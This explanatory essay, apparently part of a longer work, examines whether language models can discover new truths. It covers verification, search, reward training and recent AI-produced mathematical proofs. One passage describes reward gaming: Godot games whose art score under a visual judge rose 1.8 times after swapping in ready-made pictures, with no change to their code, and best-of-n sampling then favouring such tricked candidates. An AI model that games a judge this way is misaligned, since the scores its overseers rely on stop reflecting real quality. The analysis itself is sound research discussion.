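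Somebody would still have to find the one good attempt among the million. This need for selection is the strongest part of Sutton's case, and the objections to the rest of his case do not refute it. In his account, discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the best. Models trained only on examples can produce variations but have "no way at runtime to evaluate" them. A low sampling temperature removes individual errors from a model's answers, but it cannot replace evaluation because it favours what is already probable and makes unusual ideas even rarer.

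Sutton exempts systems that do all three steps, including AlphaZero and the programming tool Claude Code. A person who generates many pictures and keeps the best one also completes the process. He grants that developers have added more than imitation to some language models, and says the limitation applies only to the extent that a model still depends on learning from examples. Most current chatbots have also been trained with rewards, so his argument applies most directly to base models.

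### New truths and new errors

Sutton's claim can also be tested by training a model on examples and checking whether it produces anything true that the examples don't contain. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this with chemistry and genetics in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*.

They used two openly available models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, whose original training data ended in mid-2024. They trained these further on a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database and tested them on chemical formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each prompt gave the elements in a material, its desired properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed. The model had to name the exact formula. In the genetics task, it had to propose a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a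 specified pattern of activity in three types of human cell.

The models found some of the right answers even when the software always picked the most probable token and so made no random choices. This is hard to reconcile with "never both", since the answers were new relative to the training data and were right because of what the models had learned. Both models were finished chat models, so earlier reward training may have helped, but the first round of training on materials used only examples.

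The discoveries were modest. The prompts greatly narrowed the possibilities, and chemists may know about a material before a database lists it. But the test counted only exact matches with the recorded answer, so it may have rejected other materials that met the requirements.

The experiment's main purpose was to find out which training data leads to discoveries. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is the share of these one-off sightings, here 20 percent. Uzunoglu and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on data with many one-off items should likewise put more probability on things it has not seen, and so make more discoveries.

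The researchers varied the share of one-off items from 0 to 100 percent, counting a set of chemical elements as one-off if it appeared in a single training example. Discoveries rose steadily with that share for both models and both tasks. More varied data does not fully explain the rise, because it also occurred when every training set of 10,000 examples was drawn from the same 5,000 sets of elements. Letting the 20-billion-parameter model reason for longer before answering increased the number of discoveries, and the pattern remained. The pattern disappeared when the model was trained three or five times on the same examples in the second round.

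False answers increased as well. When the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data, a higher share of one-off items produced both more discoveries and more invented materials. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model's plausible guesses are true with some probability γ. The ratio of discoveries to errors among those guesses is then

γ / (1 − γ)

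If half of the plausible guesses are true, the model makes one error for each discovery, and if a tenth are true, it makes nine. A model can improve the ratio by guessing closer to what is known, but its discoveries then become less surprising. This supports part of Sutton's view. Learning from examples can produce new truths, but they come mixed with new falsehoods, and separating them requires a further test.

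### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Inventing a theory is much harder than finding a missing formula. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this ability in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system able to do this would count as artificial general intelligence.

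The cutoff matters because modern models' training data includes the history of physics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick, from pairs of competing explanations, the one that reinterpreted the evidence. In one pair, the correct choice was Einstein's account of moving bodies rather than Lorentz's, which kept the aether. Three of the cases were historical and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time with the real names, but only 48 percent, no better than chance, when neutral labels replaced every name. The Einstein case was an exception, at 100 percent in both versions, perhaps because the model could still identify it without the names.

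Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a broader version that covers other known breakthroughs. A team of experts would act as research assistants and give the system the result of any experiment that scientists of the period could have done. That would make for a fairer comparison with Einstein, who could also follow new experiments. But the results would be an external signal, so success would not show what a model can do with old texts alone.

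A few people have already built models from historical text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens written before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the falling-lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics texts without capturing how the phenomena were connected.

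Even the near miss is hard to interpret. According to its documentation, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained with rewards on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect. The rewards could have steered the model towards modern answers that its old texts did not contain.

Talkie, a larger model, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, abvx reports in *Talkie*. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built it partly to study whether such a model could predict later events or invent things that came after its cutoff. They found it hard to keep later knowledge out because historical collections contain wrong dates and digitisation errors. 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

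One way to detect such leaks is to ask a model about dated events on both sides of its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compiles 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 for this purpose. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, later text has probably got into its training data. According to the paper, a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a leaked modern account. A single leaked textbook could spoil the result of a test about relativity.

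These models are also weak by modern standards, even on questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, two versions of Talkie scored 20 and 23, while the recent models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98 and 94. Hla's training set was about 1/700 the size of the 15-trillion-token set mentioned above, and Talkie's was about 1/60. If a small model trained on little text does not find general relativity, we learn almost nothing about what a large one could do. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a large one in the usual way.

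Some researchers expect language models of any size to fail at some kinds of discovery. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein could not have inferred general relativity from patterns in observations, because there were too few relevant ones, and could not have deduced it, because nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. He had to guess an explanation first, a step philosophers call abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences given Einstein's assumptions, but calls it "structurally incapable" of making the guess.

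The history supports the first part of this argument better than the last. Uzunoglu and colleagues also regard their models' guesses about materials as a form of abduction, and some of those guesses were right. But the models were filling in a familiar kind of formula, while Einstein changed what a theory of gravity was about. An experiment that 张 describes comes closer to Einstein's case. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system instead of finding the one they shared.

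Mullainathan was more impressed by a result in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of just trying every possibility. It had still built the disproof largely by combining ideas already in the mathematical literature.

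## What search and verification add

Sutton objected mainly that models trained only on examples cannot evaluate what they produce. Developers often add this evaluation, using a proof checker, program tests or a laboratory. A model that is right once in a million attempts can then be useful, because the verifier can pick out the right attempt. What verification adds to the model's training data depends on the kind of verifier and how often it makes mistakes.

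### Generate and test

The procedure has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. The model produces many candidate answers to a problem.
2. A verifier tests each candidate.
3. The software keeps the candidates that pass.
4. Developers may train the model on those candidates and start again.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, used all four steps to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to write small video games. The model received a one-paragraph description and had to write a complete project for Godot, a program that runs games. The verifier accepted a project if Godot started it without errors. After initial training on 111 finished projects, 8.8 percent of the model's attempts at new types of game started without errors.

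The model then wrote eight games for each of the 111 training descriptions. The researchers kept 67 that passed and trained a fresh copy on these and the original projects together. After three rounds, 42.2 percent of attempts at the new types of game started cleanly. Replacing the 67 added games with duplicates of the original projects lowered the figure to 5.6 percent, so the improvement did not come from having more examples. A game that starts can still be bad, but a judge not used in training also found that the number of games that both started and followed their description rose from 5 to about 14 per 100 attempts.

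### Three ways to use a verdict

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so every question requires n attempts. Filtered fine-tuning, the method in the Godot experiment, trains the model on the answers that passed verification, which makes such answers more likely on a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses the failures. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common version subtracts this average from each reward, which gives each pass a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

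Training on failed answers has a drawback when the verifier rejects correct ones. Filtered fine-tuning only loses some training examples. In an experiment with programming problems, Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions, kept the number of training examples the same, and found no measurable loss. With reinforcement learning, wrong rejections pushed the model away from correct solutions.

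All three methods treat every right answer as equally good. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng argue that this makes training on right-or-wrong verdicts more efficient than training on example solutions. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, specifying which one to copy takes 10 bits that have nothing to do with correctness. Because right answers are rewarded equally, however, the reward does nothing to preserve variety. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model that always gives the same right answer gets as much reward as one that gives many different right answers.

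### Counting the bits

A yes/no verdict carries at most 1 bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. Suppose each of a model's attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average verdict then carries

(1/1,000) × log₂ 1,000 + (999/1,000) × log₂(1,000/999) ≈ 0.011 bits

When a model answers correctly one time in a thousand, nearly every verdict is "no", which the user expected and which therefore adds little information. The rare "yes" adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In general, finding an output that the model produces with probability p amounts to log₂(1/p) bits of selection. Ten bits is tiny compared with the billions of bits in a large model's parameters, but here it raises accuracy from one in a thousand to 100%.

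A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far best-of-n sampling shifts the model's outputs as a whole. For each output, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then averages over the outputs that the procedure returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, the shift is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

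To derive this, rank all possible outputs from worst to best, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given output. In a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n draws, u has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the shift is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

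Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every output has its own rank and a tiny probability. A yes/no verifier gives the same score to many outputs, so the true shift is smaller. For a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, the figures are:

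| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | True shift, in bits | Upper bound, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | 11.8 |

The true shift levels off at log₂ 1,000 bits because by then almost every returned answer is right, so further attempts can barely improve the results.

The chances in the table come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called pass@k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why the average rises much more slowly than the formula suggests. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2 chance on one problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance on another. Ten attempts almost certainly solve the first and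 have a 1 percent chance of solving the second, so pass@10 is about 50 percent. If both problems had the average chance of 25 percent, pass@10 would be 94 percent.

A verifier helps little if a model cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, shows that if 2ᵏ answers are all equally likely, a learner needs 2ᵏ − 1 checks to be certain of finding the right one. For a 20-bit password, that is more than a million checks. Each useful bit of information about the answer halves the number. A larger model whose predictions provide 10 such bits therefore needs only about a thousandth as many attempts, so better prediction and search reinforce each other.

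### The external-signal criterion

Li, Sun and Deng work out how a verifier changes the limit set by the data processing inequality. They call a signal S external if it influences which outputs training keeps or strengthens but is not determined by the model's current outputs.

As before, W is the world, D the training data and M the trained model. The model now depends on the world through both D and S, so the inequality becomes

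I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D, S)

The chain rule splits the right-hand side in two:

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D)

The last term is the information about the world that the signal S adds for someone who already has the data D. In the die example from the introduction, D is the first witness's note and S is the second witness's note, which adds half a bit. Li, Sun and Deng conclude that a pipeline can gain only what S adds.

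They also give a version for a single round of training, in which Mₜ is the model after round t:

I(W; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W; Mₜ) + I(W; S | Mₜ)

The two versions can give different answers, because models do not learn everything in their data. Suppose the training data contains a town's population but the model failed to learn it. A verifier that looks up the figure in the same data adds no information beyond that data, so I(W; S | D) is zero, but the model can still learn from it. The signal also has to remain independent of the model, and a judge retrained on its own verdicts loses that independence.

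The criterion limits information about the world, not accuracy. Li, Sun and Deng overlook this when they write that generated data cannot improve a model without an external signal. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They then trained the model on those solutions without checking whether they worked. Its success rate on a separate programming test rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent.

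The researchers attribute the gain to how they sampled the solutions. They blocked the least probable tokens, so the training suppressed rare slips where only one continuation works but preserved variety where several approaches could succeed. No single temperature setting does both, and adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5 percent. The researchers also compared sampling settings on the same test, which may have added a few bits of outside information, but far too few to teach a model programming.

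Huang, Block, Foster and colleagues call this kind of change "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They argue that a model cannot acquire information it lacks by training on its own outputs, but it can learn to give its better answers more often, especially if it is better at judging answers than writing them. In the experiments in *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), training a model on its own unchecked outputs could make it worse, while training it on outputs that passed its own strict checks improved it.

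### Verifiers that measure and verifiers that calculate

Li, Sun and Deng count proof checkers, program tests and outside environments alike as external signals. Their formula does not treat them alike.

Suppose a model proposes a new alloy and a laboratory measures its melting point. If the training data does not determine the result, the measurement adds information about the world, and I(W; S | D) is greater than zero. Suppose instead that the model proposes a proof, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the training data includes those rules, the proof and the data together determine the verdict, so I(W; S | D) is zero and the pipeline gains no information by this criterion.

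Search and verification add no information for a reasoner with unlimited time, who could find and check every proof without help, but an observer with limited computing time gains a great deal from them. If a model finds a valid proof after a million failures, the verifier has identified the result of a long calculation that perhaps nobody had ever carried out. Training on the proof can then save the model from repeating much of that search. The gain in mutual information is zero, as it is for any other mathematical discovery, so mutual information cannot explain why training with proof checkers works. Measures that account for computing time, such as usable information and epiplexity, can register the gain.

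A verifier contributes calculation if someone with the training data and unlimited time could have predicted its verdict, and facts if they could not. Many verifiers contribute both. Running a customer's tests on a program is a calculation, but the choice of tests provides information about what the customer wants. Running a game in Godot is also a calculation, though the training data may not include all the details of how Godot works.

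By searching, a model can find only what can be worked out from the information it already has. With a proof checker and enough computing time, it could keep proving new theorems without new data about the world. It could not learn an alloy's melting point that way unless its data already contained enough physics and measurements to calculate it.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates is right, and the verifier accepts every right candidate and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts all 1,000 right ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 wrong ones. So only 1,000 of the 10,990 accepted candidates, or about 9 percent, are right, even though the verifier errs on fewer than 1 percent of all candidates.

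Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for a system that makes n attempts and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of returning a right answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches its upper limit of a/s. In the example, a is 0.001 and s is 0.01099, so the limit is the same 9 percent. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that the candidates include a right answer, but only a 9 percent chance that the user receives one.

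The ceiling depends on the model as well as the verifier:

| Wrong candidates that the verifier accepts | Share of accepted candidates that are right, if 1 in 1,000 is right | The same, if 1 in 10 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99.9% |

A model that is right more often gains far more from the same verifier, but its mistakes can also be harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, passed a standard set of tests, compared with 31 percent for the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, nevertheless found that a program that passes is more likely to be right if a stronger model wrote it, because stronger models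 write fewer wrong programs.

This limits how far search can replace a better model. Suppose a strong model's first attempt is correct 90 percent of the time, but only 85 percent of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct. The weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason.

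A second verifier helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, and verifiers often do. If two verifiers made independent mistakes and each accepted 1 percent of wrong candidates, both would accept only 0.01 percent, and the share of right answers in the example would rise from 9 to 91 percent. Iyengar found that when eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges agreed less on wrong answers, and using nine verdicts improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

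Training also works less well when the check accepts faulty work. Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round of their Godot experiment with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 games, only 73 of which passed the strict check. The model trained on the games accepted by the lenient check did no better than before, at 8.6 percent, while training on games that passed the strict check had raised the figure to 13.6 percent. In their experiment with programming problems, the improvement was roughly proportional to the share of training solutions that were right. The model improved by 7.4 percentage points when all were right, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were.

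### How more search can make results worse

In Iyengar's formula, more attempts at a problem never reduce the chance of returning a right answer, but they increase the chance of returning a wrong answer instead of none. A wrong answer can do more harm than admitting failure.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on a set of programming tasks. They class 58 percent of the tasks as easy, and on those the model writes a right program 87 percent of the time. On the hard tasks it does so 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until a program passes, these figures imply the following:

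| Attempt | Tasks still open before it | Right programs accepted, as a share of all tasks | Wrong programs accepted, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The easy tasks drop out early because a correct program soon passes verification. Most of the remaining tasks are hard, and on a hard task a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program harms the user as much as a correct one helps, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. Stroebl and colleagues tested four real models, with the harm set at four times the benefit, and found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer.

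Verifiers that give scores can also be fooled. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing plain coloured shapes with ready-made pictures raised a Godot game's art score to 1.8 times its previous value under the visual judge normally used to grade the games, without any change to the game's code. If 1 in 1,000 candidates happens to contain a trick that earns the top score, the chance of finding at least one rises from about 1 percent among 10 candidates to almost 100 percent among 10,000. Best-of-n sampling will then return that candidate ahead of better answers with accurate scores.

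A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof avoids both problems. If it rejects a valid proof, the model can try again.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

Generate-and-test is practical only if checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Suppose a traveller wants to visit 20 cities once each and return home, but only some pairs of cities have a direct road. Checking a proposed route means looking up 20 roads. Finding one by trial and error could require trying 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Long deductions are also easier to check than to find, as *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes, because a checker only has to confirm each step, while a solver has to discover a sequence of steps that leads to the conclusion.

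Computer scientists generally believe that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. This conjecture, that P does not equal NP, is unproved. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result, that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a constant factor.

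There is a similar gap for facts, but the reason is different: recognising something is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. By Iyengar's formula, if it checked its own answers equally well, 87 percent of those it accepted would be right. That figure is probably too high, because a model may find its own mistakes more plausible than scores that somebody else altered.

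The gap between producing and verifying answers can also disappear. The models that Davidson and colleagues tested were often poor at both tasks for winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. In another experiment, they taught smaller models an invented fact and later trained them on a changed version. The models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one when shown it, so they could fail as verifiers even when they produced the right answer.

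Some claims are hard to check because they cover too many cases. One program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but it cut the decimals off other numbers. To rule out such faults, somebody has to prove that the program works for every possible input, which can be harder than writing it. The traveller looking for the shortest route through the 20 cities has the same difficulty. Adding up the length of a proposed route is easy, but there is no known way to confirm as quickly that no other route is shorter.

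## What search and reward training have found

Search guided by a verifier has produced results that no training text contained. The clearest examples come from chess, mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check an answer reliably. Researchers disagree about whether the usual reward training of language models also does this or only makes a model quicker to give answers it could already find.

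### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, the chess program described in the introduction, started with the rules, a learning procedure and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Before every move in its practice games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on the moves that looked best so far. After the game, training moved the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the next search. The rules served as the verifier because they determine who won, regardless of the network's estimate.

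Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. In their match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network made up for a much smaller search by evaluating moves and positions well. AlphaZero also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own and played them often.

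Some of what AlphaZero learned about chess was new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that were not reflected in human games, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then solved more positions of the same kind than they had before.

### Searching for better programs

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023, searches for programs. People write the outline of a program, with one function left blank, and an evaluator that scores candidates for that function. The software shows a language model some of the best versions found so far and asks for another. The evaluator runs and scores the new version. Good versions become examples in later prompts, and poor ones gradually drop out.

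Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied this to a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has several features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection previously known had 496. FunSearch found one with 512 after the language model had written about a million programs.

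Anyone can verify the larger collection without trusting the language model. Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set with them, so a checker only has to confirm, for each of the collection's 130,816 pairs, that the third card is not in the collection. The collection came from the model's suggestions, the evaluator's scores and the outline that people had written. The researchers did not train the model on the problem.

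AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can edit whole programs. Its best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs 48. A computer can confirm almost instantly that such a scheme works by comparing 4,096 coefficients with their required values.

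The web page *Strassen, minus one* points out that DeepMind claimed only to have beaten the best known method "in this setting", and that other people added the claim that the record had stood since 1969. Some older methods also need 48 multiplications or fewer, but they don't work when the entries are themselves matrices, so nobody can apply them recursively to larger matrices.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

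Saving one multiplication is valuable because a large matrix can be split into 16 blocks, each block into 16 smaller ones, and so on, and the saving recurs at every level. With 49 multiplications per level, multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^2.807 operations, and with 48 it takes about n^2.792. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2026, decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371.

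In early October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. It starts from the multiplication of polynomials, which are expressions such as 5 + 2z. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, took one trick from that proof and generalised it, and the first step is simple enough to follow here. Suppose A, P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄ each have two terms, and the task is to find AP₁, AP₂, AP₃ and AP₄. Multiply A by the three differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄, then add the results after multiplying the second by z and the third by z². Nearly everything cancels:

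A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

AP₁ has only the powers 1, z and z², while z³AP₄ has no powers below z³, so both products can be read off from the sum. The other two follow by subtraction, so three multiplications give four products.

This is not yet a saving, because the differences have three terms each instead of two. But a longer chain leaves a gap between the first product and the last, and Pass uses that gap for part of another product without making the polynomials any longer. The result is c + 2 products, one of them partial, from c multiplications. Repeating the trick in many variables and converting the result to matrices gives a method with any exponent above

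(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25.

OpenAI's proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass supplied an explicit algorithm, but its enormous fixed overhead makes it useless in practice. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result to every number system in which division works, and showed that the same ingredients cannot give an exponent below 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proved the bound another way. It kept the AI proof's constructions for multiplying polynomials, but derived the bound from them through an inequality that it proved with methods from 1981 and 1990.

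In November a second OpenAI proof showed that no method can be faster. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses that method to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words on a list are all different. Each node in the network takes at most three bits as input. Another theorem sets a minimum size for such networks. Repeated compression would take them below that minimum, so the faster method cannot exist.

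Many researchers had expected ω to be exactly 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it. He had not expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A model that repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have given the wrong answer.

The same is true of the Paul Erdős conjecture mentioned earlier, which an OpenAI model disproved. It concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, mathematicians had widely believed for decades that no arrangement could improve much on a square grid. Pooling opinions, as described earlier, would have strengthened that belief.

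### The permanent and the cheapest network

For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up one product for every way of choosing entries with exactly one in each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 20 by 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

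In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude, and OpenAI published its own about four hours later. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog by two specialists, gives Anthropic's bound. Up to a constant in the exponent, any calculation of the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

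2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the two proofs as similar. Each has an elaborate compression step and ends with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something different from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme mathematicians had built to attack this question. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

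The third result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length or cost. An example is the shortest layout of cable that joins a group of towns. The best earlier method that made no random choices had a running time that grew slightly faster than the size of the network. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented one that takes linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. They wrote that 6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

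People and proof checkers contributed differently in each case:

| Result | From the model | From people | From the proof checker Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 9/4 | Both proofs | The theory from the 1980s behind the upper limit; later, an explicit algorithm | Confirmed that the exponent is 9/4 in every number system with division |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | The proof, the 70-page paper and its translation into Lean | Valiant's formulation of the problem; help with the presentation | Confirmed the proof, which runs to about 73,000 lines |
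| Linear-time spanning trees | The main ideas | Checked, simplified and clarified the argument | No reported role; the researchers did the checking |

The details of Claude's part come from *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Lean did the checking that people would otherwise have had to do by reading, but it did not supply the ideas in any of these proofs.

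### Old methods and new steps

The models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so their proofs could still be new arrangements of known parts. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's October release, using an AI system to read the papers and search for earlier versions of each idea. The judgements are provisional and vary from proof to proof. Many of the proofs apply a known theorem in an area where nobody seems to have used it before. One settles a question about an infinite group using a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a fixed distance.

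The search found no precedent for other techniques. Xie judged the central inequality in the proof that ω is at most 9/4 to be a new way to bound ω, although the overall argument followed a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that OpenAI's manuscript did not cite. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks of twentieth-century mathematics. The proofs therefore partly recombine existing ideas, but doing so produced answers that specialists had sought for decades.

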